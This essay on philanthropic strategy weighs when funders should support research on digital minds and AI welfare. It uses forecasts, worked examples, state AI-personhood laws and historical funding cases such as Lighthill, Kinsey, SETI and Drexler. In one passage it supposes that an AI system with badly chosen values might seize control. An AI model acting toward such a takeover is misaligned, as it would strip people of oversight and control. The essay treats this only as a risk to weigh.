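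Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this argument, because examples from business suggested that such sequences need a couple of years at most.

He thought that early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as later work. If both of his estimates are right, an early hour spent building a field is worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research. The estimates are rough, but they suggest a funder could reject a detailed research project as premature and still pay for a workshop on the same subject.

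Funders can't easily grow a movement without funding research. Ord acknowledged that some early studies are needed to find out whether a risk is credible, and that academics may not take a subject seriously until they see good work on it. A movement that stays abstract for too long will also struggle to keep its members. Students are unlikely to choose a career in digital minds if nobody can show them a good paper on the subject.

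Ord based his timetable on forecasts from a survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, and recommended leaving much of the specific research to later decades.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, instead took uncertainty about dates as a reason to prefer, other things being equal, earlier work and work on risks that might come early. If a risk has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, someone who waits ten years to start has at least a 20 percent chance of being too late, while work done now might help whenever the risk arrives.

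### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known argument that AI safety was premature. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he told a journalist that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might become a problem in hundreds of years, after people had settled the planet. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and said he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant.

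He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, the day after a Google system won at the board game Go. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he didn't object to others forming committees to study the subject, but didn't want to be on one. He was far more concerned about AI replacing jobs.

Ng's timescale now looks badly wrong. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete about half the time. That length rose from a few seconds in 2020 to around ten hours in early 2026. Berger noted in his letter that by March 2026 METR was struggling to continue its measurements because models could complete most of its tasks. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't show that AI will turn against people,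 but the possibility is no longer too distant to take seriously.

Ng was more accurate about methods. He said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and researchers did not publish the basic design behind today's language models until 2017. Anyone who studied the particular weaknesses of 2015's systems therefore risked the nearsightedness that Ord described. But some early work was still useful. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he found the seminars he attended in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* rather frustrating. He was later struck by how much the early foundational work on AI risk had mattered.

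In the same 2015 interview, Ng said that most people he talked to didn't think AI research was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Many people would say the same today. His mistake about capabilities is a reason to distrust confident predictions of centuries of delay. But it isn't evidence that software will ever feel anything, because a system could do a programmer's job without having any experiences.

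### How much growth is worth

A simple example shows why growth can justify a very early start. Suppose a funder can pay for one researcher now or one in ten years. If the field grows by 30 percent a year and the first researcher's influence grows with it, starting now leads to 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, researchers in ten years. Let *q* be the chance that the early work is still relevant by then. If irrelevant work is worth nothing, starting early is better when

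*q* × 13.8 > 1

So *q* only has to be a little over 7 percent. A funder could be fairly sure that a new field was asking the wrong questions and still do better by paying for it.

Investing the money makes waiting somewhat more attractive. At a return of 5 percent a year above inflation, the funder could afford about 1.6 researchers after ten years, which raises the threshold to 12 percent. If the money tripled, the threshold would be 22 percent.

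The example is too generous in other ways. Most of those 13.8 researchers might have joined the field anyway. The number of publications on AI rights that Harris counted was growing quickly long before the field had much dedicated funding. If four out of five researchers would have joined without the funder's help, the early grant adds only 2.8 researchers. Growth can also stop when a field has recruited everyone who finds it naturally interesting.

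Early work can make a bad first impression too, and other fields have lost support after promising too much. Suppose 50 researchers would enter the field within ten years without an early grant, but the grant has a 10 percent chance of producing clumsy work that puts half of them off. The expected loss is 2.5 researchers, so the grant has to add more than that to be better than waiting.

| Assumption | Chance of staying relevant needed to justify starting now |
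|---|---|
| Ten years of growth at 30 percent | 7% |
| Growth stops after three years | 46% |
| Four in five researchers would have come anyway | 36% |
| A 10 percent chance of putting off half of a field of 50 | 25% |
| The previous two assumptions together | No chance is high enough |

Starting early looks almost obviously right in the first row, but in the last it is a mistake even if the work is certain to stay relevant. A funder therefore has to estimate how many people would have come anyway and how likely embarrassment is. Enthusiasts for a new cause will probably underestimate both.

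The risk of a bad first impression can also be a reason to start early. If respectable funders and careful researchers stay away, less careful researchers may shape the field's reputation. OscarD (2026) argues in *Is AI welfare work puntable?* that the first researchers in a field have a disproportionate influence on its methods and reputation, and that early funding could prevent eccentric or unreliable people from dominating it. OscarD quotes Robert Long, who works on AI welfare, as worrying that people might associate the field with wild speculation or psychedelics.

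### The bets that funders remember

In a letter of March 2026, Berger argues from experience for starting early, under the heading "Early bets compound". Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The work felt highly speculative, and the field lacked both talented people and a clear strategy, so the organisation mainly funded training programmes and new research centres, and let grantees try different approaches. Ord had recommended a similar approach the year before.

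Berger's main example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to what became MATS. The programme's cohorts have since grown by at least 50 percent a year, and it now admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants. The 30 percent growth in the worked example seems modest by comparison, although one programme can grow much faster than a whole field.

Berger also describes grants to groups that campaign for more housing. Many academics already believed that zoning rules raised housing costs, but almost nobody was organising around the issue, so a few modest grants made Open Philanthropy the movement's largest funder. Its grantees later led campaigns for major housing reforms in New York and California. The cause was early in a different sense from digital minds, because it lacked political organisation rather than research.

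Funders mostly talk about grants that succeeded. If Open Philanthropy made 20 grants like the one to MATS and 19 failed, it spent $5 million to get one very good programme. That is about 3 percent of what it gave to technical AI safety in 2025, and looks like good value. If it took 400 such grants, costing $100 million, the strategy looks much worse. A fairer test would record the outcome of every small grant a funder made in a given year. Coefficient Giving has a public grants database, so an outsider could do much of this.

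### Whether digital minds can wait

The best argument for postponing work on digital minds is that AI may soon be much better at it than people. OscarD makes this argument before partly rejecting it. Progress on consciousness may require breakthroughs in a famously difficult part of philosophy, and near-term AI systems will be few compared with those that might exist later. After an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities increase very quickly, AI systems might do the equivalent of millions of years of human research in months. For now, people could concentrate on keeping control of AI and preventing anyone from using it to seize power, then later ask AI systems what people owe digital minds.

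In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that preparing now for nanotechnology has limited value, because it will probably arrive late enough for AI to help. But they argue that people shouldn't postpone work on a problem that will arise before AI can help, or whose solution depends on an opportunity that will soon disappear. They include digital minds in the second group because early rules and habits could last. The last major treaty on outer space, for instance, has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

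#### Who would decide

Postponement also depends on somebody asking the AI systems for advice and acting on it. OscarD describes two ways this could fail. A small group, or an AI system with badly chosen values, might take control before anyone had thought the question through. Or no one might be in control, and different groups might settle space with whatever views on digital minds they already held. Early views would matter a great deal in both cases.

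OscarD thinks these possibilities weaken the argument for waiting but don't defeat it. If a future in which people reflect wisely is worth 100 and one in which they don't is worth 5, making the worse future 1 percent better adds 0.05, while moving one percentage point of probability from the worse future to the better one adds 0.95, or 19 times as much. By this calculation, preventing a disastrous takeover comes first. But a future that mistreats vast numbers of digital minds could be worth far less than zero, and improving it would then add much more value.

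OscarD estimates that AI safety receives perhaps 50 to 100 times as much money as AI welfare, so a small amount of money could make a large difference to AI welfare. Experienced researchers are scarcer than money, and moving them from AI safety would do more harm. This is a reason to fund philosophers and lawyers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

#### What could settle early

People who want to start now usually point to factory farming. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist because it became established before people thought seriously about it. The public would probably reject it if someone proposed it for the first time today. A profitable way of using AI systems could become just as hard to change.

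The comparison can also support waiting. Birnbaum points out that concern for others often collapses when it requires sacrifice, as it has with farm animals. People may express sympathy for AI systems now and lose it when AI takes their jobs. If incentives matter that much, an early norm will survive only if it is easy to follow or if a law penalizes breaking it.

Some laws are already in place, but they oppose recognizing AI as conscious or as a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or make related rules. Idaho and Utah have passed such bills, followed by North Dakota and Tennessee. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records the governor's signature on Tennessee's law, though The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness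 Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in June. In March, Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2.

Denying personhood to AI has support in both parties. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky was introducing a bill to do this. The bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, which is a sensible aim whether or not AI systems can suffer.

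The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it objects that such laws permanently close the question of AI personhood, because a legislature can repeal its own laws. But someone would have to persuade legislators to spend time and political capital on a cause that most voters find strange. Others can also act while funders wait, as Idaho did when the field had hardly any dedicated funding.

Company decisions may be harder to notice than laws. According to *Digital minds takeoff scenarios*, a few people may soon make lasting choices about AI systems' values, including whether they want independence or are content to serve. Companies replace their models often, so a bad design could disappear within a year. But it is more likely to last if companies reuse the document that describes how a model should behave, or if AI systems help write the instructions for their successors. Anthropic's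 version of this document already discusses AI welfare.

How companies treat current models may also affect whether later models trust those companies. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* suggests that people might want to make deals with AI systems, such as offering rewards for cooperation. A future system would have more reason to believe such an offer if companies had a record of keeping their promises, and companies can't build that record at the last minute.

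#### Who calls it premature

People on opposite sides accuse each other of acting too soon. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, wanted the industry to start setting norms immediately against AI that seems conscious, even though he considered research on AI welfare premature. He objects to the research mainly because he thinks users aren't ready for it. But a norm about how conscious AI should seem is also an early decision about digital minds, and companies would make that decision better if they knew more about the subject. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that the state laws are premature because legislators can't resolve a scientific question by declaring an answer.

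Opponents of AI rights are already making their case. The 27-page paper *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) argues that personhood for today's most advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. Hoel and Aguirre think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. Whether or not they are right, a legislator who reads their paper would benefit from an equally careful reply, and writing one requires funding.

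Early advocates could still do harm by choosing norms that might turn out to be wrong and hard to change, or by campaigning for AI rights in a way that could make the subject partisan before researchers understand it. OscarD therefore recommends modest measures, such as letting AI systems leave conversations, and would postpone most of the hard technical and philosophical work. Some of that work is necessary sooner, because people who know nothing about consciousness couldn't check an AI system's answers about it. Birnbaum makes a similar point about trusting whatever solution AI produces.

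### How much time is left

In early 2025 MacAskill said he took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive in three to five years. At the end of 2026, that is just over one to just over three years away. Forethought gives a broader estimate, that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and will quite possibly begin within a decade. Berger has repeatedly and wrongly expected progress to slow, and he now considers continued fast progress the default. A funder should probably plan for timelines of anywhere from about two years to several decades.

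If time is short, the argument for postponement is much weaker, because many decisions will come before AI can give trustworthy advice. The argument from growth is also much weaker. A field that grows by 30 percent a year multiplies early effort only 2.2 times in three years, and a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish after companies and governments have made the most important choices. Funding established scholars who can change subjects quickly would achieve more. If progress slows, training students becomes the better investment again, so it makes sense to fund some of both.

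Short timelines also affect which kinds of work are realistic. Legal frameworks typically take years or decades to develop, so *Open strategic questions for digital minds* gives more weight to technical design if AI advances quickly. Opponents of AI rights have an advantage because a legislature can pass a short bill denying AI personhood in one session, while a workable system of protections would need courts, definitions and a way to tell which AI systems it covered.

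A funder that still prefers to wait could decide in advance what would prompt it to act. Forethought suggests a similar approach to the intelligence explosion, in which governments might agree to recognise it once AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without such a marker, each step can seem too small to justify a change of plan. For digital minds, an obvious marker would be the first law or company policy on the subject, and both already exist.

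## When caution protects a field and when it blocks discovery

A donor who turns down an unconventional cause for the sake of other causes is relying on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. Related causes share a reputation.
2. Backing a strange cause lowers that reputation.
3. The loss outweighs what the strange cause is worth.
4. A funder that turns the cause down now can take it up later.

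If all four are true, a donor is wise to refuse even a cause they think is important. But any of them can be false, and a funder can check some of them fairly easily.

### Testing the premises

A funder could test whether two causes share a reputation by asking 20 legislative aides which groups they associate with "AI safety". If no aide names one that researches digital minds, the two subjects have separate reputations, at least for now.

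An experiment could test whether support for a strange cause lowers that reputation. Researchers could describe an AI safety group to several hundred officials, tell half of them that its main donor also funds research on machine consciousness, and ask everyone how much they trust the group. If the two halves gave similar answers, the donor would have much less to fear. The experiment would probably cost less than a research grant.

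Comparing the loss with the value of the cause is harder, because nobody can measure the value of something that hardly exists. A donor can easily picture a hostile newspaper article, but has to work out the value of a discovery that nobody has made. Because the article is easier to imagine, donors lean towards refusing even when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss.

A funder can take up a cause later only if the researchers, the evidence and the opportunity to use the results will still be there. The cause must also become easier to support in the meantime, because if it looks just as strange in ten years, funding it then will be just as embarrassing.

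The last two premises depend on each other. Let *L* be the expected loss to other causes from a grant, and *W* the good it would do beyond the funder's next best use of the money. Let *d* be the share of *W* that disappears if the funder refuses now. If waiting avoids the loss, refusing is better when

*L* > *d* × *W*

Suppose *L* is $1 million and *W* is $5 million. If waiting would lose 10 percent of *W*, refusing the grant costs $500,000 and saves $1 million, so the donor should refuse even though *W* is larger than *L*. If waiting would lose 40 percent, refusing costs $2 million, and the donor should make the grant. The decision changes at 20 percent, so the donor needs to know how much value a delay would destroy as well as how good the cause is.

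Four past cases show how these premises can hold or fail. In three of them, scientists lost money or official support, and in the fourth, an engineer never had much of either.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In the late 1960s the University of Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world with a serious AI programme. Donald Michie, who ran it, wanted to build intelligent robots. Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory, who had joined him from Cambridge, wanted to use computers to study the mind. The founders soon fell out. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), they also argued over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970. Howe recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that their main sponsor, the Science Research Council, heard about the quarrels.

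In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to the mathematician Sir James Lighthill and asked him to review the field of AI. The historian Jon Agar found the letter in Lighthill's papers. In a talk printed with Handby's *The Coming AI Tsunami*, Agar quoted Flowers's remark that AI was the preserve of experts and "perhaps sometimes plausible charlatans". In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that the council had steered a report that appeared independent. Lighthill wrote in the council's *Artificial Intelligence* that he would describe how the subject appeared to a lay person after two months. He charged £491.40 for 39 days of work.

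Lighthill approved of research on automation and of computer models of the brain. He dismissed work meant to join the two, which he associated with building robots, and doubted that AI was a coherent field. The council published his report in 1973 with replies from scientists. Michie defended the Edinburgh work, but Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

Howe remembers a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, which lasted about a decade. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. This was a strong reaction to Lighthill's report, which had praised much of the field. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) offers an explanation from his time on a government research board. Members who had no firm opinion tended to follow anyone who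 expressed one, and most people in the scientific establishment hadn't read the report and knew only that it was unfavourable.

Funders can expect people to remember a refusal better than the reasons for it. Lighthill had objected to one kind of research, and the council was worried about one quarrelsome department, but the damage reached everyone who used the name "artificial intelligence". *To every thing there is a season* (Georghiou, 2018) recounts that when British researchers wanted to revive the subject around 1981, they called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to escape the stigma of the report.

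The new name appeared in the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing initiative the government launched in 1983. The research council spent £6 million on Alvey work in 1984–85 and budgeted £11.4 million for the next year (Hansard, 1985). Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. So British funders rejected AI and later funded it again, as cautious donors hope to do.

But the return of funding depended on work that had continued while money was scarce. In those years, Edinburgh researchers developed a version of the programming language Prolog, which strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project. Britain created Alvey in response to that project. If funders had stopped everything in 1973, they would have had less reason to return and fewer people to fund when they did. Even after funding returned, Georghiou and his fellow evaluators found that Alvey projects struggled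 to recruit and keep staff, and that few British companies were able or willing to use the results.

Historians disagree about how much harm the report did. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes the common story that AI went through a general collapse in the 1970s. Membership of the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Funding did tighten at some leading American laboratories, but Congress had told the Pentagon's research agency in 1973 to pay only for work with a direct military use, a decision that had little to do with Lighthill. The membership figures are consistent with Howe's account, since AI could shrink in Edinburgh while it grew elsewhere, and they suggest that a national funder's caution does less damage when other countries continue the research.

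In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote that the reorganisation after his report had allowed AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. Lam judged, with 17 years of hindsight, that Lighthill had been right more often than wrong. Lighthill had been too gloomy about machine translation, but in 1990 no company yet sold a program that could transcribe continuous speech. Such programs reached ordinary customers in 1997, which fits his view that the real benefits of AI were at least 25 years away. Even if he was right about the date, the country still needed people who knew the subject when those benefits arrived.

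### Kinsey and the Rockefeller Foundation

Alfred Kinsey was an expert on wasps at Indiana University who turned to studying human sexual behaviour in the late 1930s. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of this work through a committee of the National Research Council. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his first grant, in 1941, was $1,600. By 1947 he was getting $40,000 a year, half of what the foundation gave the committee.

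The foundation knew the work was risky. Kinsey wrote in 1944 that the police had arrested and investigated his team. Alan Gregg, the foundation's director of medical sciences and Kinsey's strongest supporter, assured him that nobody there was thinking of repudiating him. When Kinsey's book on men became a bestseller in 1948, the foundation's leaders found the public criticism milder than they had expected.

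Scientific criticism worried the foundation more. Most of Kinsey's volunteers were white and college-educated, so his figures might not describe Americans in general. The foundation sent statisticians to Indiana, but Kinsey rejected their advice to use smaller samples. His royalties had also become far larger than his grant, and Gregg proposed reducing the support gradually. Kinsey replied with 13 arguments for continuing it, the first being that the public would see the foundation's departure as a vote of no confidence. In 1949 the board agreed to three more years of funding, provided the royalties went back into the research.

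Kinsey's book on women came out in 1953 and caused more outrage. Members of Congress investigating foundations accused the Rockefeller Foundation of weakening American morals and so helping communism. The foundation stopped funding sex research in 1954.

Accounts of that decision differ. OutHistory's *The Kinsey Institute* attributes the loss of funders to immense political pressure after Representative B. Carroll Reece formed a committee to investigate Kinsey's backers. The Rockefeller Archive Center gives more ordinary reasons: Gregg had been promoted, responsibility had gone to Warren Weaver, who vehemently opposed the work, and the foundation was tired of controversy and thought Kinsey could live on his royalties.

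The archive holds the foundation's own records, so it has better evidence, but its staff also have some reason to be kind to the foundation. Gregg had raised the royalties in 1948, long before Reece's committee existed, so they were a real consideration. But they had not been enough to end the grants in 1949. Something else had changed by 1954, probably the political attack, the loss of Gregg's protection, or both.

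The attack shows that a grantee's reputation can reach a donor, even through an intermediary. It also casts doubt on an assumption behind the four premises, that refusing to fund work prevents the damage. By 1954 the foundation had already paid for two famous books, which its critics could keep mentioning, and the critics had much larger complaints. TIME's *We Pay Our Way* reported that the foundation's president, Dean Rusk, sent Reece's committee a sworn statement rejecting, among other things, the charge that foundations had caused a "revolution" in the early 1930s. Ending one grant was unlikely to satisfy anyone who believed that charge.

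Before making a grant, donors should decide how much controversy they can tolerate, because a donor who withdraws funding after a scandal has already suffered most of the harm and also gives up the research. Withdrawing may still spare the donor from the next scandal, which was a serious concern with an author like Kinsey.

Kinsey scrambled for other money after the Rockefeller Foundation left in 1954, and he died two years later with much of his research unpublished. His institute survived under Paul Gebhard, and later researchers reanalysed the data, so the subject recovered in a way that Kinsey's own work could not. The controversy has also lasted, and The Independent reported that Indiana legislators decided to curtail the institute's funding in 2023, almost 70 years after the foundation left.

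The loss from the funder's withdrawal depends on how good the unfinished research would have been. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Kinsey Reports* criticizes Kinsey's science but credits his books with radically changing popular views of sex. Better sampling might have addressed some of his critics' objections, and a funder that stayed could have kept asking for it.

### NASA and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

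NASA began studying ways to listen for radio signals from other civilisations in the 1970s, and politicians mocked the idea. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave it his "Golden Fleece" award for wasting public money, and he later persuaded Congress to remove the project's funding for 1982. The astronomer Carl Sagan talked him out of his opposition, and Congress restored the money the following year.

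On 12 October 1992, NASA began a full search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It planned to spend about $100 million over ten years on two projects, a close study of roughly 1,000 nearby stars and a less sensitive survey of the whole sky. A year later Congress ended both at the urging of Senator Richard Bryan, who joked about hunting Martians at the taxpayer's expense. The programme had cost about $12 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of NASA's budget.

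The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, then raised money from technology entrepreneurs, including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore and Paul Allen. NASA lent its equipment, and the institute ran the study of nearby stars as Project Phoenix from 1995 to 2004. It examined about 800 stars and found no signals. Nobody paid to continue NASA's survey of the whole sky.

Stephen Garber, a historian at NASA, blames the cancellation on several things that came together in 1993. Congress was anxious about the budget deficit, the search had few allies among other scientists or aerospace companies, and people associated it with flying saucers. Some astronomers who worked on it emphasize ridicule more, and remember that people at NASA could hardly mention the subject for years afterwards.

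Events in October 1993 support part of each explanation. Congress also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Nobody was ridiculing the accelerator, so a project evidently didn't need to seem strange to lose its funding that month. But cancelling an $11 billion accelerator saved a serious amount, while cutting $12 million made no real difference to the deficit, and ridicule helps to explain why senators bothered with so small a sum.

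This case is the most encouraging for a donor who hopes that others will step in. The cause was cheap, its supporters were rich, and the work could move from a government agency to a non-profit almost intact. But the new donors chose to save only half of it, and their support was irregular. Allen later paid for much of a new telescope array in California, which opened in 2007 with 42 of a planned 350 dishes. It shut down for several months in 2011 because nobody was covering its running costs. Large-scale funding came only in 2015, when the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years.

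The delay probably did little lasting harm to the science, because the stars that NASA meant to study in 1993 are still there. Some of the people who knew how to study them had gone, but later astronomers had better receivers and much faster computers. A funder can be cautious about a question like this without losing much. But when companies or legislators need research before they make a lasting decision, the results are much less useful if they come afterwards.

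### Drexler and official nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by placing molecules precisely. He expected it to make goods extremely cheap, but warned that badly designed machines might copy themselves until they consumed the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical defence of the idea, and testified about it to a Senate subcommittee.

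President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and the government spent about $464 million on it in 2001. Almost all of this money went to nanoscale chemistry, materials and electronics, and hardly any went to Drexler's programme.

Scientists in the new field had technical and reputational reasons to keep their distance from Drexler. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay that drew on Drexler's warnings and proposed giving up some lines of research. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had lobbied for the initiative, argued that Drexler's machines could never work, because a mechanical hand would be too big to manipulate atoms and the atoms would stick to it. When he debated Drexler in print in 2003, Smalley also accused him and his supporters of frightening children.

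In 2003 Congress passed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An early version required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final text replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already using.

Donors had never given molecular manufacturing much money, so none withdrew. Officials and scientists built a large programme under the name Drexler had used, nanotechnology, and left him out. This seems to have protected the field. Federal spending on nanotechnology kept growing through the decade, and talk of grey goo never led to serious restrictions. But nobody can say whether the field would have done as well with a small budget for Drexler's ideas.

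Nobody knows what the field lost through the exclusion, either. In 2006 a committee of the National Academies, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the question for Congress and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. If Smalley was right that the machines were impossible, as he may well have been, the field lost nothing by ignoring them. But the programme had spent billions of dollars by 2006 without settling the matter, and one percent of its first-year budget, or $4.6 million, would have paid for some useful experiments.

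Historians disagree about how much nanotechnology owed to Drexler. Patrick McCray describes him as a visionary whose promotion helped create the enthusiasm that officials later used. Cyrus Mody's history gives more weight to new microscopes that let scientists see and move single atoms. On McCray's account, Drexler's strange idea helped a respectable field get started and then became an embarrassment to it. This history is relevant to donors who want to protect AI safety from association with work on digital minds, because AI safety was itself considered strange until recently.

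The scientists who rejected Drexler had both a technical and a reputational reason to do so. Outsiders couldn't tell which had decided the matter, and the scientists themselves may not have known. A funder in that position can ask what experiment would change its mind. If there is one and it costs little, refusing to pay for it suggests that the funder's main concern is its reputation.

### The case for backing odd ideas

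In *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky said he was willing to support work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing if the possible benefit was large enough. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failed projects. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill. The heiress Katharine McCormick paid scientists to develop it in the 1950s, when respectable funders avoided the subject.

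Karnofsky expected the best bets to look odd because if an important idea fits conventional wisdom, someone has probably funded it already. The good ideas that remain tend to contradict experts, lack strong evidence or sound embarrassing. Most odd ideas are still bad, so he wanted funders to study a subject deeply before betting on it.

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $30 million would normally do. Despite a 90 percent failure rate, the funder has done three times as much good as $10 million normally would.

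Investors in new companies reason the same way, but they can lose only what they put in, while a donor can lose more. If one of the nine failures also does $25 million of damage to the donor's other causes, the ten grants together lose $5 million. Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to a donor who refuses because a project will probably fail, but a much weaker one to a donor who fears that the project will hurt something else. The disputes over Kinsey and the search for alien signals were both of the second kind, since few of the opponents in Congress were worried about the chance of failure.

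The essay also leaves open how often hits occur. Later in 2016, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford described Karnofsky's policy as one in which 90 percent of grants might have no impact. He found the policy plausible but wanted a concrete study of how often hits occur. Coefficient Giving supports its approach with case studies of highly successful philanthropy, which show that hits happen but not how often.

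Coefficient Giving now describes more moderate expectations. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. A funder with results like these has less need to accept every alarming proposal, because its ordinary grants also do good.

Even a skilled funder would have trouble showing that the strategy works. If each grant has a 5 percent chance of becoming a hit, a funder that makes 20 of them has a 36 percent chance of getting none. A board reviewing those results after five years might conclude that its staff had poor judgement and switch to safer grants. A board could also mistake a reckless grantmaker's luck for skill and give them a larger budget.

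### Why missed discoveries are hard to see

A funder can err with a strange cause by backing work that ends in scandal or by turning down work that would have become important. People notice a scandal within days and know whom to blame, but they don't notice a missed discovery, because the researcher took another job and never wrote the paper.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 strange proposals would cause a scandal and another 5 would each start an important field. A funder that accepted all 100 would have five scandals to explain, probably years before the successes were obvious. If it refused them all, its trustees would see no mistakes, even though it had missed five important fields.

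Learning from experience makes this worse. After each scandal, staff add a rule that might have prevented it. Nothing prompts them to remove a rule, because nobody can point to the discovery it blocked. An organisation can steadily become more timid this way, even if its staff are sensible and each new rule sounds reasonable.

A funder that avoids a subject misses more than the applications it turns down, because the best opportunities may never become applications. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving that many of its best grants existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation.

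However, the harm that cautious donors prevent is also invisible. If Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 prevented a scandal, nobody will ever read about it. The famous stories of rejected genius are about people who found support elsewhere and succeeded, so they make refusal look more foolish than it usually is. Most rejected ideas were probably bad. The four historical cases have a similar bias, since Kinsey, Michie, Drexler and the radio astronomers all became well known enough for historians to study. We would learn more about the harm caution does from a cause that died after one unanswered letter, but it would have left no record to study.

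Funders can recover some of the missing evidence. They could record why they refused each strange proposal and check on the applicants five years later. Comparing proposals that barely won funding with those that barely missed it would be especially informative, because the two groups should be of similar quality. A funder could also choose at random among proposals that pass a basic check, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done with some of its grants since 2013. If the randomly chosen projects did as well as those staff picked, the staff's caution would be adding little.

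### Five questions to ask before refusing

To apply the inequality *L* > *d* × *W*, a funder needs to know more about a strange cause than how good it is. Two questions help to estimate the loss to other causes, two concern how much value a refusal would destroy, and one is relevant to both.

Reputational risk depends partly on how closely people connect a cause with others. The Lighthill report hurt researchers who had nothing to do with robots because they and the robot builders all used the name "artificial intelligence". Drexler and the chemists were also fighting over a shared word, "nanotechnology". A funder can sometimes reduce the risk by supporting the work under a different heading or through a university department.

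How much caution a grant needs depends partly on whether it pays for research or advocacy. Researchers can report a negative result, and other researchers can correct their mistakes. Campaigners have already chosen their answer and try to spread it widely, so their mistakes are more public and harder to take back. Research can still bring reputational risk, as it did for Kinsey and for the astronomers whom Senator Bryan mocked. But Kinsey's interviews caused little trouble for the foundation until he published a bestseller, which suggests that publicity matters more than the subject.

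A refusal does less harm if another funder is able and willing to pay, so the donor should check whether one exists. The astronomers found billionaires to fund half of their programme, but Kinsey struggled even with large royalties. Another willing funder is less reassuring when the project could do harm, because the most optimistic funder may back it even if the others were right to refuse (the unilateralist's curse).

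Waiting is riskier when the funder can't undo the delay. The stars will still be there to study later, but a researcher may die or leave the field, and a legislature may act before the research is done. British AI recovered after ten years partly because a small group had kept working. A donor who isn't ready to fund a full programme might therefore pay to keep two or three people in the subject, which is a cheap way to keep open the option of returning.

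A funder that openly explains a refusal helps other donors to step in, and if the explanation is narrow, it also protects related work. If the Science Research Council had announced in 1973 that it was worried about one department's management and still wanted AI research elsewhere, British universities might have lost less confidence in the subject.

Answering these questions mainly requires an uneasy donor to state which fact their unease depends on. The questions don't produce a score, and a donor could reasonably give most weight to delay for one cause and to publicity for another.

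### One research grant and one campaign

A funder might receive two proposals about digital minds. In the first, a philosopher and two computer scientists ask for $300,000 over two years to test whether an AI model's statements about its internal states match what researchers can measure inside it. In the second, a new organisation asks for $3 million to run advertisements in one American state in favour of legal rights for some AI systems.

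| Question | Research grant | Rights campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with other causes | Moderate, since AI safety researchers study the same models | Strong, since legislators may hear about it alongside AI safety bills |
| Inquiry or advocacy | Inquiry, and the answer could be no | Advocacy for an answer that researchers haven't reached |
| Other funders | Several, though few are taking applications at any time | Probably few, and their willingness may be a warning |
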